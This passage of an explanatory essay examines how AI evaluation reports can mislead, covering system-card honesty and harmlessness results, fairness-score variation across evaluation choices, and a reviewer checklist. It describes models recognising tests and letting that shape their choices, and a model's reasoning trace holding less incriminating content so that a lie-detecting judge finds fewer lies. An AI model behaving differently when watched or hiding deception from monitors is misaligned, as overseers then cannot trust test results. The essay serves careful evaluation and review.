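| Invented inputs, such as a file the user never sent | Less likely than in previous models |
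| Harmful requests in a single message | Undesirable responses somewhat more often than recent Claude models |
| Longer conversations | About as good as Mythos 5 |
| Harmless requests on sensitive topics | Rarely refused |

Anthropic describes these results separately in the card's summary, so a reader can see that honesty improved by some measures and worsened by others. This is much of what a report on rival definitions should do, but the summary does not specify which measure should count most for which use.

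Anthropic's results for factual questions include a merged figure, a net accuracy score, on which Mythos 5.1 was slightly below Mythos 5, within the margin of error. If the score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, each wrong answer cancels one right answer. A hospital would probably weight wrong answers more heavily.

When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported one overall level of misaligned behaviour from its automated behavioural audit, which tests a model in simulated scenarios. This level covers both deception and cooperation with users' misuse. Anthropic described it as low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. But a model that deceived users less and helped wrongdoers more could have the same overall level, so readers would need the separate scores to rule this out.

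The difference between a card and the announcement of the same model can be considerable. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company reports the best scores of any model to date on the audit, which it calls its most comprehensive alignment test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 has more mixed news on harmlessness:

- On harmful requests in a single message, the model gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.
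- In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations.
- As an agent, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, but also refused malicious requests least often.

The agent tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, so they do not measure what customers would experience. The announcement links to the card and is not false, since the audit and the refusal tests measure different things. But someone who read only the announcement would not learn that the model did worse than its predecessor on some measures of harmlessness.

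The list of measures also changes between cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, had honesty sections on false premises, pressure and invented inputs. The honesty chapter of the Mythos 5.1 card, from September, covers factual errors, pressure, bias towards the model's own work, and copied answers. That card's audit still covers invented inputs. These changes make some honesty measures easier than others to track over the five months.

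Anthropic defines honesty as a cluster of truthfulness, calibration and non-deception, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the April card. "Truthfulness" there means asserting only what the model believes, so it corresponds to a belief definition of honesty, not a truth definition. Readers should check how a definition is worded, because its name can suggest a different one.

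Changes in how a model reasons can also affect its scores. OpenAI says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. A judge that looks for lies there could find fewer in Astra even if the two models lied equally often. Anyone comparing the two models on such a test should report this difference beside the scores.

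Models also often recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, Anthropic's judge found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post argues that Anthropic says little about how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If it makes a model behave better, it could raise the scores under every definition at once, so readers could not detect the problem by comparing the scores.

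### How far evaluation choices can move a fairness score

A developer can also change a score considerably without changing the model or the definition. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) measured how much fairness scores can change this way. They used American census data to predict whether people under 65 who earned less than $30,000 a year had public health insurance.

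Their fairness score, the equalized odds difference, compares racial groups. They calculated the largest gap between groups in the true positive rate, did the same for the false positive rate, and took the larger of the two:

score = max(largest gap in true positive rates, largest gap in false positive rates).

Zero means that every group has the same rates, and 1 is the worst possible result.

The first of two studies varied nine decisions about building the model, such as the type of model, whether to include race as a predictor, and the cutoff for a positive prediction. Combining all the options gave 61,440 models, whose fairness scores ranged from 0 to 1. Fairness was only weakly related to accuracy (a correlation of 0.19), so developers could often have chosen a fairer model without losing accuracy.

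Two decisions explained most of the variation in fairness. How the researchers split the data between training and testing explained 37.5%, the cutoff explained 8.1%, and the combination of the two explained another 31.3%. Few developers would expect the split to matter so much. The pattern was very similar when the researchers repeated the analysis with five random seeds, but it comes from only one dataset.

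In the second study, they left each model and its predictions alone and varied only the evaluation:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| How to group people by race | White people against everyone else, or every group separately |
| Whether to remove certain groups from the test data | Keep them, or remove those already left out of training |
| Whom to test the model on | Everyone, or one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles or people without a military background |

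This gave 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to evaluate each model, and 61,440 × 28 = 1,720,320 scores. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.8%, the scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

Simson and colleagues examined a model whose score varied by a typical amount across evaluations. It scored 0.638 when they tested it on everyone and compared every group separately, and a perfect 0 under another evaluation. A model with more variation went from 1, the worst score, to 0. The researchers call picking a favourable evaluation in this way "fairness hacking". Kristof Meding and Thilo Hagendorff had used the term for switching to a more favourable fairness metric, but here the metric stayed the same.

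Combining groups can hide a gap between them. Suppose a model correctly identifies 60% of the white people who have public insurance, 80% of those in a second group and 40% of those in a third. If the second and third groups are equally large, their combined rate is 60%, so comparing white people with everyone else shows no gap. Comparing the three groups separately shows a 40-point gap between the second and third.

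Some of the variation in the study's scores is probably noise. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data. If a subset has only two people with public insurance from a group, that group's true positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one such group can determine the whole score. The perfect scores are suspicious too, because large groups rarely have identical error rates. They may come from subsets with hardly anyone outside one group.

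The 28 evaluations are also not equally defensible. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage removing small groups, but included it because researchers do it. Their results therefore show how far a dishonest evaluator could move a score rather than how much careful evaluators would disagree.

They recommend publishing the full set of scores so that readers can see where the chosen score falls among them. Re-evaluating a finished model takes little work because its predictions are already available. They warn against using the method to search for the most favourable evaluation, and they do not treat a good score as proof of fairness.

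The study used conventional prediction models, so it applies to a language model's honesty only by analogy. But someone designing an honesty test faces similar choices, such as whether to include role-play, whether to pool topics, and which kinds of user to simulate.

*SafetyRepro* gives more direct evidence about language models. It tested three small open models on five benchmarks related to alignment, varying the prompt, the number of worked examples, the randomness of the replies and the scoring method. On every benchmark, changing these settings alone could reverse the order of two models. On XSTest, which measures needless refusals, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible orders, or five of the six using only standard settings. The models were compressed to run on ordinary computers, and larger models might be more stable.

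### Other ways to mislead readers

The simplest way to make a model look good is to report only the definition it does well under. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example with two older models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions:

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

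o4-mini would look slightly ahead in a report that gave only the share of right answers, and far behind in one that gave only the share of wrong answers. When outcomes add up to 100%, as they do here, a report should give all of them. A reviewer can also search for the model's published scores under other definitions and ask why the report omits them.

Picking the highest of several scores tends to overstate a model's performance, because that score is often high partly by chance. Suppose a model's true score is 80% under each of ten definitions, and each definition is tested with a different set of 500 questions. The highest of the ten measured scores will be nearly 3 points too high on average.

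An evaluator can also pad the set with near-copies of a flattering definition. A rough check uses *r*, the average correlation between the scores across models. If *k* measures vary by similar amounts, they carry about as much information as

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. Five measures with an average correlation of 0.9 are worth 5 ÷ 4.6, or about 1.1. Different definitions can also correlate this strongly if both depend on capability, so comparing their verdicts on individual transcripts is a better test.

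Some disagreements between definitions are only noise. Suppose two models are equally honest under three definitions and the tests' errors are independent. Each test is then equally likely to favour either model, so all three favour the same one only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, an evaluator could write that "the more honest model depends on your definition of honesty" when the models do not differ. A reviewer should look for a confidence interval for each difference between the models' scores. There is evidence of a conflict only if one model clearly leads under one definition and the other clearly leads under another.

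The opposite mistake, dismissing a model's poor score under one definition as a problem with the judge, is just as convenient for a developer. A second judge and a sample of human labels should settle whether the judge is at fault.

Developers can also train a model to score well on one measure. This is legitimate when the training improves the behaviour the measure is supposed to track, but a problem if the model learns the test's format or typical situations and behaves as before elsewhere. Suppose a model's score on a public honesty test rises from 60% to 90%, while its score on new questions written under the same definition rises from 60% to 65%. Most of the improvement did not carry over, so the 90% is a poor guide to how the model will behave in use.

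New tests are most useful when the developer could not have trained on them. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after its September 3 release to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. The company added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A reviewer should ask whether each test in a report was built after training. Such a test may still resemble the training data, so its date is helpful but not conclusive.

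### Whether several scores let developers escape judgement

Some people will object that a page of scores confuses readers and protects developers, who can usually find one definition under which their model does well. The system cards partly support this objection. The card for Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and few buyers will read it. Anthropic published mixed results for Opus 5.5 but led its announcement with a favourable one.

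A single score doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to choose the definition or the weights behind it. If the hospital had judged Marlow's honesty only by the truth of its replies, the developer could have raised the honesty score by shortening them, and patients would have received less information.

A report can include several scores and still lead to one decision. Under the hospital's rule, Marlow 2 either qualifies for a particular use or doesn't, and its developer cannot change the result by pointing to a better score under another definition. Someone other than the developer, such as the buyer or a regulator, has to set the rule, because the developer could choose limits that its model already meets. A developer that writes its own rule can at least publish it before testing.

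The objection is stronger for a public leaderboard, because its readers use it for different purposes and no single rule can suit them all. It can still let readers choose the definition they care about and see the ranking under it, although some will choose carelessly or not at all.

To reduce the confusion, evaluators can put only the headline, the scores for each definition and the decision on the first page, and move the rest to an appendix. They can also try a draft on a few intended readers. If readers of the Marlow report cannot say which version makes more false statements and which leaves out more facts, the evaluator should rewrite it.

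### A checklist for reviewers

1. Use the written definitions to label a few transcripts yourself. If you cannot decide on a label, the definition is too vague.
2. Compare the report with the registered list, and ask for a reason wherever they differ.
3. Search for the model's scores under definitions that the report leaves out.
4. Check that each score comes with the number of questions, an interval, and a range across prompts and judges.
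5. For every claimed conflict between definitions, check that each model has a clear lead under at least one of them.
6. Ask for the transcripts on which two similar definitions disagree. If there are none, count the definitions as one.
7. Find out which questions, topics or groups of users the evaluator removed or pooled, and ask for the scores without those changes.
8. Check that the evaluator used the same definition, judge and settings for every model and every version.
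9. Ask which tests the developer built after training, and whether the model showed signs of recognizing them.
10. Put the model's worst score next to the headline. If a reader of the headline would be surprised by that score, ask for a new headline.
11. Check that the decision rule is older than the results, and ask how many times the developer ran each test.
12. Read at least 20 transcripts, including some from the definition with the lowest score.
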